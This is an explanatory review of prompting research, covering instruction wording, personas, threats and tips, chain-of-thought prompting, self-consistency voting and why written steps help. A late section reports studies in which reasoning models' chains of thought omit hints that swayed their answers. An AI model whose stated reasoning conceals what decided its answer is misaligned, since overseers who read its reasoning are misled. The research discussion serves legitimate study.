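A model can do well with a good instruction without using what the instruction means. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this by giving models bad instructions for natural language inference. One pair of sentences consisted of a report that nobody had yet found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq and a claim that somebody had. They put one of more than 30 templates between the two sentences. Some templates asked the right question ("Are we justified in saying that …?"), some asked a misleading one ("Is that grammatically correct?"), some contained an irrelevant remark, such as a tip about boiling fish flakes for stock, and others added no words.

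When given a few solved examples, every model did as well with irrelevant remarks as with proper instructions. Most of these tests changed the models' weights, so they don't test prompting alone. But GPT-3 received its 16 examples in the prompt, and it did about equally well with proper, irrelevant and misleading templates. It did clearly worse only when the template left out the text between the sentences.

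Without examples, only the instruction-tuned T0 models did much better than chance. T0++, which was trained on the most tasks, was the only model that did better on average with proper instructions than with each of the other kinds. But it scored 78% when asked whether the text was grammatical, the same as with a proper instruction. If it had judged grammar, it would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%, because all the sentences are grammatical.

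The choice of answer words mattered more than the question. With 32 training examples, ALBERT, a small model, had a median accuracy 22.2 points lower when "no" stood for "follows" and "yes" for "does not follow" than when the words had their usual meanings. T0 often learned faster from an irrelevant question with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a proper question with "cat" and "dog". This resembles Min and colleagues' finding that demonstrations help mostly by showing the inputs, the possible answers and the layout. Two related sentences followed by a yes-or-no question may be enough to identify the task.

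Webson and Pavlick had assumed that people would do badly with such instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this on online workers in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*. Each worker saw one test item before any others. When an irrelevant remark separated the two sentences, people usually still judged whether the second followed from the first. They scored 79% when the remark was a complaint about Middle English grammar, and four instruction-tuned models scored between 67% and 83%. Ignoring an irrelevant remark is therefore poor evidence that a model misunderstands its instructions.

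People and models did respond differently to misleading instructions. The researchers chose sentence pairs for which the stated task and the inference task had opposite answers. People did the stated task, while T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to do inference anyway. GPT-4 behaved most like people, but its results varied widely between instructions. When asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, it gave the inference answer every time.

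Among newer models, larger ones follow unusual instructions much better. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, asked Qwen3.5 models for the opposite of a film review's true sentiment and counted how often each model gave the true sentiment anyway. They included only reviews that the model had classified correctly under an ordinary instruction. The table gives averages over three wordings.

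| Weights | Accuracy with the ordinary instruction | Gave the true sentiment when asked for the opposite | Standard deviation across wordings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 82.5% | 93.6% | 4.7 |
| 2 billion | 84.6% | 84.1% | 7.4 |
| 4 billion | 89.1% | 36.8% | 29.8 |
| 9 billion | 90.4% | 49.9% | 36.9 |
| 27 billion | 92.0% | 8.6% | 5.3 |

The smallest model was already good at the task, but its answers almost never reflected the change to it. The performance of mid-sized models depended heavily on the wording. Larger models did not always do better. On one set of arithmetic problems with an instruction to return twice the answer, the 27-billion-parameter model gave the undoubled answer 17.7% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the 9-billion-parameter model.

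Farajidizaji and Raina switched off the models' reasoning mode and, for sentiment, looked only at the first token of the answer, so a model could not write down the true sentiment before reversing it. The same models might do better with room to reason. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) suggests that the problem extends beyond small models and artificial tasks. It reports a marked gap between how well models follow conventional and counterintuitive instructions, and models often used bullet points after being told to avoid them.

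### Valid instructions in unfamiliar words

Instruction tuning could teach a model to recognize particular phrasings rather than to follow instructions in general. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, asked 36 graduate students in language processing to write instructions for tasks in MMLU and BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection of language tests. The researchers compared the resulting 319 instructions with ones from the models' training data.

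All five models did worse with the new instructions. Their average accuracy fell by between 2.2 points, for the 11-billion-weight Flan-T5, and 5.6 points, for the 7-billion-weight Alpaca. The paper's text gives an average drop of more than five points, but its detailed results do not support that figure. The effect varied widely between tasks. Alpaca's accuracy at sorting texts into several categories fell from 32.1% to 16.4%, while most models' MMLU scores changed by less than a point. Sun and colleagues found that the students' MMLU instructions produced internal activity in Flan-T5 similar to that from the training instructions, which may explain why the students' instructions did little harm.

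Accuracy also varied more across the new instructions than across the familiar ones. On question answering in BIG-bench Lite, the standard deviation of the 11-billion-weight Flan-T5's accuracy was 8.5 points across new instructions and 1.8 across familiar ones. Unfamiliar wording affected larger Flan-T5 models, up to 11 billion weights, at least as much as smaller ones.

On seven BIG-bench datasets, this Flan-T5 model did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a correct but unfamiliar one. Both instructions called for the same form of answer, so the wrong one may still have shown the model what to produce, much like the "yes" and "no" in Webson and Pavlick's templates.

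A valid description of a task can also favor one answer over another. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, gave three small instruction-tuned models the same inference task with prompts that emphasized support, contradiction or missing information, and found measurable changes in the labels the models chose. The correct answer is the same for all of these prompts, but they are not neutral rewordings because each draws attention to a particular answer.

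### Descriptions compared with examples

A description can state a rule that examples leave unclear. A few labelled film reviews may not show how to classify one that praises the acting but pans the film, whereas a single sentence can explain how. Examples are better at showing the form of an answer. When Wei and colleagues added them to FLAN's instructions, results improved in every cluster of tasks they tested, especially where answers were long or complex, as in translation, and the choice of template made less difference. Examples do not help every later model, though, and DeepSeek's R1 is one exception.

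A description and a set of examples might put a model in the same internal state once it has identified the task. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues tested this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025). They used function vectors, the compact task representations that Todd and colleagues had extracted from prompts with examples, and extracted them from prompts with descriptions as well. The tests covered about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Adding such a vector to a model with no instruction in its prompt raised accuracy from under 20% to over 50% in the best models.

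The two kinds of vector came mostly from different attention heads. The two sets of 20 most important heads had seven in common in the three-billion-weight Llama 3.2 and four in the eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average, so the mechanisms overlap but are largely separate. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which could help explain why people often combine descriptions with examples. But adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from steering the model more strongly.

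Vectors from descriptions worked much better in models with instruction tuning or similar training than in their untuned versions. In three cases, a tuned model's vector also improved the untuned version's results. This suggests that those untuned models could already use a representation of the task but were worse at deriving it from a description. The study covers small models and simple tasks, and Davidson and colleagues note that a common representation may exist in a form that function vectors do not capture.

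### Expert roles, threats, tips and politeness

Many popular additions to a task description give no new information about the task, such as a role ("You are an expert mathematician"), a threat, an offer of money or "please". Requests to reason are also popular, and they change what a model writes before its answer.

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested 12 roles on six models. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a brief one and 66.3% with a long one. In one case, a 7-billion-weight Mistral model correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least three with two dice, but got it wrong when given the role of a mathematics expert. Hu and colleagues also cite Zheng and colleagues (2024), who found no reliable benefit across 162 roles.

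Roles did help with style and format. On MT-Bench, where another model grades answers out of ten, long descriptions of an expert role raised scores by 0.65 points for extracting information from a text and by 0.60 for science and engineering questions. They lowered scores for programming by 0.65. The higher science scores probably reflect better-organized answers, since a role adds no facts. On one test, a "safety monitor" role raised the share of harmful requests that a model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%.

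Two models trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 scored higher in reasoning, programming and science when given almost any role, whether or not it matched the subject. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the longer prompt, which would mean that the expertise in the role made no difference.

Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them". *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton School report, tested eight additions to the prompt on five models from 2024 and 2025, including "If you get this wrong, I will kick a puppy!" and tips of a thousand or a trillion dollars. With each prompt, every model answered the GPQA Diamond questions and 100 engineering questions 25 times. The engineering questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options.

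Five of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt on GPQA were statistically significant, and chance would produce about two at the usual 5% threshold. On MMLU-Pro, ten comparisons were significant. All but one of these 15 differences occurred in two Gemini models. The largest gain, close to ten points on MMLU-Pro for Gemini 2.0 Flash, came from a story about a mother's cancer treatment and a billion-dollar reward. An email threatening to shut the model down sharply lowered both Gemini models' MMLU-Pro scores, because they responded to the email instead of answering the question.

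Accuracy on individual GPQA questions rose by up to 36 points and fell by up to 28. Some of these changes are probably sampling noise. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, the difference between two sets of 25 runs has a standard error of 14 points, and the experiment included thousands of such pairs.

The group's earlier report on politeness, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (2025), gives stronger evidence of an effect on single questions. Meincke and colleagues ran each GPQA Diamond question 100 times with "Please answer the following question" and 100 times with "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's accuracy on some questions differed by up to 60 points, in either direction, but the differences evened out over the whole set. The temperature was zero, so a small shift in probabilities could have changed the answer in most runs. Saying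 "please" might therefore change the answer to a single question, but the user can't know beforehand whether the new answer will be better.

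## Chain-of-thought prompting and why it helps

Threats, tips and polite phrases change a model's average score very little, but chain-of-thought prompting more than tripled the score of Google's largest model on school arithmetic. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and reported this result. Earlier researchers had trained models on large collections of worked solutions. Wei and colleagues instead used worked solutions as the demonstrations in a few-shot prompt, and eight were enough.

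### One arithmetic problem, with and without steps

In one of the eight demonstrations, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the question is how many he has now. An ordinary few-shot prompt gives only the answer, 11. A chain-of-thought prompt includes the steps before the answer, showing that two cans of three make six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. Both prompts end with a new question about how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys six more. The model answered 27 after the ordinary prompt. After the chain-of-thought prompt, it followed the same pattern, writing that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

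To answer correctly right away, the model has to do both calculations before it produces the number. If it writes the 3 first, that 3 becomes part of the text it works from, and only one addition remains.

The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that three families of models solved with each kind of prompt. The GPT sizes are Wei and colleagues' best guess.

| Model | Weights | Answer only | Steps, then answer |
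|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT | 350 million | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Small models did worse when prompted to write out steps. Their steps were fluent but illogical, and they often didn't reach an answer that the scoring program could read. Wei and colleagues concluded that the method helps only at around 100 billion weights, although their results show it tripling the score of the 62-billion-weight version of PaLM. The threshold applied to the models of 2022, and versions of DeepSeek's R1 with as few as 1.5 billion weights now write chains of thought.

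Wei and colleagues also read 50 of LaMDA's correct solutions and found sound reasoning in nearly all of them. An exception was a problem in which a third of 36 sunbathing penguins go swimming and another third go into a cave. The model calculated that 12 went to each place, then answered that 12 were left without subtracting. Of 50 wrong solutions, 46% contained only a minor mistake, such as a calculation error or one missing step, and the rest showed serious misunderstandings. Bad arithmetic caused few of PaLM's errors, since an external calculator raised its score only from 56.9% to 58.6%.

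The method also worked when other people wrote the steps. Two more members of the team wrote their own for the same eight questions, and LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% with them. A deliberately terse version gave 11.1%, still well above the 6.5% without steps. Style mattered more on some other tasks. When asked whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, LaMDA scored 99.6% with one person's steps and 71.4% with another's. Two of the researchers could not write steps that worked for reversing a list of five items, but a third wrote some that worked perfectly.

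### Equations, dots and late explanations

Compared with an ordinary prompt, a chain-of-thought prompt leads the model to write an equation, makes it produce more tokens before the answer, and contains more text about how such problems work. Wei and colleagues changed the demonstrations to test each of these differences separately. The table gives the results for the largest LaMDA model on GSM8K and on MAWPS, a set of word problems, many of which take only one or two steps.

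| Contents of the demonstrations | GSM8K | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 43.2% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 50.1% |
| Row of dots, then answer | 6.4% | 41.3% |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1% | 43.6% |
| Reasoning in words, then answer | 14.3% | 57.9% |

Equations alone helped on the easier problems but not on GSM8K, so the gain from chain-of-thought prompting there does not come simply from having an equation to evaluate. The hard part is turning the story into an equation. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20. When asked for an equation, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25, which confuses minutes with points. The expression happens to equal 9, the right answer, but LaMDA evaluated it as 6. When it wrote out the steps in words, it found that Mike scored 5 points in the second 20 minutes and 9 in total.

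One experiment tested whether extra tokens alone improve a model's answers. Before answering, the model wrote as many dots as there are characters in the equation needed to solve the problem, and it did no better than when it answered immediately.

Demonstrations that put the answer first contain the same reasoning, so they should be just as good at activating relevant knowledge, but they didn't help either. To help, the model's own steps have to come before its answer, where they can affect it. This result doesn't rule out that the steps help partly by stating a useful fact before the model answers.

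### Voting over several chains

A single mistake can spoil a chain, and greedy decoding produces only one chain per question. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed sampling several chains and taking the most common answer. They called this self-consistency. It rests on the fact that many different chains can lead to the same answer:

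P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | chain, question) × P(chain | question)

An answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains that lead to it, so the most probable chain need not lead to the most probable answer. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and put the stops 40 miles apart. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer of 25 miles, one by computing 60 − 20 − 15 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45. If the faulty chain had a probability of 30% and each correct one 20%, the faulty chain would be the most likely single chain, but 25 would be the more likely answer, at 40%.

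Nobody can add up all possible chains, so the vote estimates the sum from a sample. If each of five independent chains is right with probability 0.6, the probability that at least three are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If each chain is right with probability 0.4, the same calculation gives 0.32. On a set split evenly between the two kinds of question, voting would leave the average accuracy at exactly 50%. Voting makes the model more reliable on questions it usually gets right and less reliable on those it usually gets wrong.

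That calculation requires a true majority, as when there are only two possible answers. When answers are numbers, the wrong ones tend to differ from one another. A correct answer with a probability of 40% will win a large vote if three wrong answers have 20% each. This helps explain how LaMDA's accuracy on GSM8K could rise from 17.1% to 27.7% with 40 chains per question, even though most of its single chains were wrong. PaLM's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

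Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave that chain, adjusted for length. PaLM scored 74.1%, about the same as with equal votes, because the model gave right and wrong chains similar probabilities. Agreement between chains was more informative, since the winning answer was correct more often when a larger share of chains gave it. A user can therefore treat disagreement as a warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because a model can repeat the same mistake.

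Changing the prompt produced much less useful variety than sampling did. When LaMDA answered each GSM8K question 40 times, with the demonstrations in a different order each time, a vote over the answers was 19.2% accurate. Self-consistency with 40 chains takes about 40 times as much compute as generating one chain, though Wang and colleagues found that five or ten usually bring most of the gain.

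### More steps in sequence

The best-developed explanation of why chains help is that they allow more serial computation, in which each operation builds on earlier ones. A transformer passes every token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of earlier layers. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations can build on one another before the answer, however long the problem is. When the model writes an intermediate result such as "3", that result goes back in at the first layer, and the next calculation can start from it. A dot is the same whatever the model has calculated, so it can't carry a result forward. Adding dots lets the model do more calculations in parallel but doesn't allow a longer sequence of them, which would explain why the dots failed to help.

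Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved versions of this idea for evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They used whole numbers modulo a prime so each number could be a single token. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers must answer directly, its size has to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. If it writes out one operation at a time, five layers of fixed width are enough for arithmetic expressions of any length, and four are enough for equations.

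The first half of that result, the impossibility, assumes that two classes of problem, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different. TC⁰ roughly contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, including those a transformer can answer directly. NC¹ allows the depth to grow slowly with the input, and Feng and colleagues showed that both tasks are at least as hard as anything in NC¹. Most theorists believe that the classes differ, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (August 2026) still described the gap between TC⁰ and the larger classes that chains make accessible as a belief.

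How much a chain of thought adds to what a transformer can compute depends on the chain's length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes this for a slightly idealized transformer, with chain length expressed as a function of the input length n.

| Steps before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
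| About log n | Little more, and the paper gives no concrete problem for which this many steps help |
| About n | Any task of tracking which of a fixed number of states a process is in, such as the order of five shuffled cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P, which ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time |

For an input of 1,000 tokens, the second row means about ten steps and the third about a thousand, so a brief comment before the answer probably won't help much on a long problem.

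These theorems state what a model could do with some setting of its weights, but they don't show that training will find that setting. Feng and colleagues tested whether it would by training small transformers on four tasks, including arithmetic and equations, with a million examples of each. Three-layer models trained to write out their steps were almost perfect on all four tasks, although some of the equation problems needed about 500 tokens of correct working. Models trained to give only the answer mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, even with more layers. In arithmetic, the models trained on written steps still exceeded 95% accuracy when 30% of the training examples lacked a step and contained a wrong token.

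In principle, a model can perform the extra steps without writing them out. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses transformers that feed their internal state through the same layers repeatedly, which also lengthens the sequence of operations. An ordinary language model gets this longer sequence by writing out its steps.

The theory shows that any fixed number of layers becomes too few as problems grow. But the cafeteria problem takes only two operations and a large model has dozens of layers, so limited depth alone probably doesn't explain why such a model answers 27 under ordinary prompting.

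### Joining facts that seldom appear together

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, looked for the explanation in the training data. Their example is a question about the climate of France's capital. Articles about France name Paris as the capital, and articles about Paris describe its climate, but few texts go directly from "France's capital" to "oceanic climate". A model can bridge the gap by first writing that the capital is Paris. If A is what the question gives, C what it asks for and B the missing link, then

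P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A)

where the sum runs over the possible values of B, and C depends on A only through B. The model has learned both factors on the right from texts where the two things occur together. It has had little chance to learn the left side directly.

The formula has the same form as the one for self-consistency, with B in place of the chain, a similarity that Prystawski and colleagues point out. Drawing B several times and averaging reduces the random error from a single guess at B.

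To test the idea, researchers built artificial worlds of 100 yes-or-no variables, some of which influenced others, and trained a small version of GPT-2 on a million descriptions of each world. Each description covered only a cluster of neighboring variables, and 25 strongly related pairs never appeared together. The researchers then gave the model one variable from such a pair and asked for the probability of the other. Its estimates were much better when it first generated other variables that it selected itself than when it answered immediately.

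Three comparisons support the explanation. Irrelevant intermediate variables did not help. For pairs that had appeared together in training, direct answers were already close to perfect. When the variables in each cluster had little influence on one another, the model had learned no reliable links between them, and generating steps did not help. Training on local clusters and reasoning at answer time was also more efficient, since a model trained on nearly all the variables at once, including the 25 pairs, needed over three times as much training to answer directly with the same accuracy.

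One of Wei and colleagues' demonstrations fits this account well. The question is whether a pear would sink in water, which few texts discuss, and the written steps give the density of a pear and compare it with that of water. With demonstrations of this kind, PaLM's accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, rose from 68.6% to 77.8%. But the artificial worlds are far simpler than language, and Prystawski and colleagues consider their results more relevant to zero-shot reasoning than to prompts with worked demonstrations.

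### Reasoning or imitation

Both explanations assume that the steps help the model reach its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model mostly reproduces reasoning patterns from its training data, and that its chains of thought become unreliable when a problem departs from those patterns.

In one study, researchers trained models from scratch on strings of letters, so they had full control over what the models had seen. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, which can be the same, and the model writes the intermediate string before the final one. On combinations from the training data, the whole chain was right every time. When the training data contained three of the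 four possible combinations and the test used the fourth, the share of fully correct chains fell to 0.01%.

In that test, the intermediate reasoning was always right, but the final answer was almost always wrong. The researchers also trained a model on the two operations in one order and tested it on the other. All the final answers were right because the order doesn't affect the final string. But every chain was wrong because the model wrote the steps in the order it was trained on. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three and five letters, often adding or dropping letters to produce four.

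Wang and colleagues found similar evidence when they replaced the numbers in the steps of their demonstrations with random ones, so that a line might state that 7 + 6 = 5. LaMDA's score on GSM8K fell only from 17.1% to 14.9%. Like the random labels in Min and colleagues' experiments, the false sums still showed the model the form its output should take. The result does not show that the model's own sums are imitation, since it had to calculate correctly to solve the new problems.

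Sean Goedecke, a blogger, replied that such a toy model cannot support broad conclusions about reasoning models, partly because reasoning probably requires language. Zhao, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that letter strings may miss much of the richness of language, and that they cannot measure how far a test question is from a commercial model's training data, because that data is undisclosed. They did find similar trends when they fine-tuned two open language models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, on the letter tasks.

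A stronger reason for caution is that the training data contained only three combinations of two operations, which is very little from which to learn that operations can be combined freely. Performance also recovered quickly once examples of the missing combination made up about 0.015% of the data used for further training. Feng and colleagues trained models on arithmetic expressions with 1 to 15 operators, and the models still did well on expressions with 16 to 18. The contrast with the four-letter strings suggests that models generalize to new lengths when their training covers many lengths.

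Wei and colleagues found that a large model could partly generalize to longer names than those in its prompt. Their demonstrations showed, step by step, how to join the last letters of two-word names. PaLM then solved 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names, while prompts without steps failed at both lengths.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues also offer a theorem that limits the error on new problems to at most the training error plus a term that grows with the distance between training and test data. This upper limit allows large errors far from the training data but does not show that they occur, and it would hold just as well for a model that writes no steps. The experiments do show that a correct-looking chain and a correct answer don't always occur together. They don't show how far the chains of a model trained on much of the internet can generalize beyond its training data.

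### Where written steps help and where they hurt

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) combined results from earlier papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, and found that chain-of-thought prompting produced large gains in mathematics and formal logic and much smaller ones on other tasks. On MMLU, models were about equally accurate with and without chain-of-thought prompting unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Most of the benefit came from carrying out symbolic operations, which the models did less well than a program built to solve such problems.

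The pattern agrees with the argument about serial computation, since algebra needs many operations that build on one another, while a question about a legal term may need none. The effect of chain-of-thought prompting also depends on how hard the problem is. On one-step problems from MAWPS, it lowered the accuracy of the largest GPT model from 90.9% to 88.8%, but on a harder subset it raised accuracy from 33.8% to 91.7%.

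Gains outside mathematics are less predictable. Wei and colleagues asked models whether sentences about sports were plausible, and chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM's accuracy from 80.5% to 95.4%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, PaLM gained less than two points and the largest GPT model fell from 79.5% to 73.5%. Wang and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting could lower accuracy on natural language inference. On one dataset, PaLM scored 85.8% with direct answers and 81.0% with one chain of thought, but a vote over sampled chains raised its score to 88.4%.

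People do worse on some tasks when they deliberate. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2025), Ryan Liu and colleagues used such tasks to look for cases where written reasoning might harm models, and found that it can lower their accuracy too. On *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense puzzles, extended reasoning had mixed effects. It helped with questions about what someone means in a social situation, where the literal reading is wrong. On puzzles with a trick of wording or a tempting error in physics, the model sometimes started with the right answer and reasoned its way to a wrong one.

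Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens, so the length of their reasoning also matters. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as chains grow longer. On trivial problems, reasoning models may write tens or hundreds of times as much as other models for almost no gain, and some keep reasoning even when told to answer directly.

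One explanation for why longer chains of thought can be less accurate is that mistakes accumulate. If each step is right with probability 0.98 and the model never corrects itself, all the steps are correct 82% of the time in a ten-step chain but only 36% of the time in a 50-step chain. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes this kind of explanation to Wu and colleagues, who also found that the best length gets shorter as models become more capable. The paper itself proposes that the cause is instead a limit on how much the model's attention can handle.

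Hard questions often lead to both long chains of thought and wrong answers, so a correlation between the two is weak evidence that length does harm. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) provides better evidence from an experiment on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. Long deliberation went with failure on such questions, and limiting reasoning tokens reduced the problem. The models also tended to start from the answer options and look for a justification, and they did better when they had to reason first and then compare their conclusion with the options.

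### Whether the steps reveal what decided the answer

A chain of thought is faithful if it shows what led the model to its answer. A correct or convincing chain of thought can still be unfaithful. Suppose the right option happens to be (A) in every demonstration in a few-shot prompt, and the model picks (A) for the new question because of that pattern. It may still write several sensible-looking sentences about the question that never mention the pattern.

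Researchers have been concerned about unfaithful explanations in chain-of-thought prompting for almost as long as the method has existed. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) addressed the problem, and recent work such as *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) still cites the paper. In a common test since then, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that favors one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain mentions the hint.

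Reasoning models often fail this test. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that reasoning models in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues disclosed their use of a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found unfaithful chains tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a long chain is not a sign of openness.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 study by Young in which the faithfulness rates of 12 open models, with 7 to 685 billion weights, ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The paper also cites evidence that rewarding only correct answers during reinforcement learning lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy. This is plausible because such training doesn't reward the model for mentioning everything that influenced its answer.

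Another approach is to damage the chain and see whether the answer changes. Zhao, Tan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues in which final answers often stayed the same after the researchers corrupted or removed steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes a more recent experiment in which corrupting a step stopped having any effect beyond 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, apparently because the answer was already fixed by then.

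The two kinds of test measure different things. A chain can omit a hint and still contain the calculation that produced the answer, and a model can recover from a corrupted step because it has detected the error. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that faithfulness also varies with where and how a prompt signals the user's preferred answer. A paper listed in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) makes a similar point about scoring in its title, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*. Percentages from different studies therefore can't be compared directly.

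METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, responded to this research in 2025 with a post arguing that chains of thought may be highly informative despite their "unfaithfulness". The theory of serial computation suggests one way both sides could be right. A model can follow a hint without mentioning it in the chain. But if a problem needs more sequential operations than the model has layers, the model has to pass intermediate results through the written text, so checking the steps means checking at least part of what produced the answer.

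## How the wording of the request to reason changes results

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) introduced zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, which replaces demonstrations with a trigger phrase, "Let's think step by step". With this phrase, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 solved 40.7% of GSM8K problems, compared with 10.4% when it answered immediately. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, its accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%.

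### One call for the reasoning and one for the answer

Demonstrations show a model how to end its response, so software can easily find the answer. A trigger phrase doesn't, so Kojima and colleagues ran the model M twice for each question x:

z = M(x, t)
ŷ = M(x, t, z, a)

The first prompt contains the question, followed by "A:" and a trigger phrase that asks the model to reason. The model continues this text with its reasoning. The second prompt repeats the first prompt and the reasoning, then adds an answer phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The first number in the model's new output counts as the answer, so "probably 375 and 376" becomes 375.

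The wording of the second call can itself have a large effect. On StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, the trigger phrase appeared to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. But guessing would score about 50%, so most of the replies behind the 12.7% score probably contained no usable answer. With the plainer answer phrase "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without the trigger phrase and 52.3% with it. The gain on MultiArith was real, since the model still scored 79.3% with the trigger phrase and the plainer answer phrase, almost the same as before.

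Some of the errors came from the reasoning. The model sometimes produced the right answer, then kept writing and changed it. On CommonsenseQA, the trigger phrase lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. For a question about where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the expected answer was a child's room. The model wrote that a child's room is usually in a house and chose "house".

With eight worked examples, the model solved 93.0% of MultiArith problems and 48.7% of GSM8K problems, more than with the trigger phrase. But unlike the trigger phrase, the examples have to suit the task. With worked examples from CommonsenseQA, the model solved only 27.0% of MultiArith problems.

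### Sixteen phrases on MultiArith

Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on MultiArith with text-davinci-002. They called a phrase instructive if it encourages reasoning, misleading if it discourages reasoning or misdirects it, and irrelevant if it has nothing to do with reasoning. Thirteen of the phrases appear below.

| Kind | Phrase | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructive | Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
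| Instructive | First, | 77.3% |
| Instructive | Let's think about this logically. | 74.5% |
| Instructive | Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2% |
| Instructive | Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3% |
| Instructive | Let's think | 57.5% |
| Instructive | The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Misleading | Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| Misleading | Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7% |
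| Misleading | By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3% |
| Irrelevant | By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5% |
| Irrelevant | Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
| Irrelevant | It's a beautiful day. | 13.1% |
| None | | 17.7% |

Shortening "Let's think step by step" to "Let's think" lowered accuracy by 21 points. Part of the reason is that the phrase comes at the start of the model's answer, so the model continues as if it had written those words itself. Even "First," is likely to be followed by a first step, although it isn't an instruction.

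Most of these comparisons test whether a phrase gets the model to reason at all, rather than how rewording the same request changes results. One phrase asks for a wrong answer, so its low score might mean that the model followed the instruction. Comparing only the full sentences that ask for steps or logical thought is a fairer measure of sensitivity to wording, and their scores range from 70.3% to 78.7%. MultiArith has 600 problems, so a gap of one or two points could easily be chance, but a gap of eight is unlikely to be.

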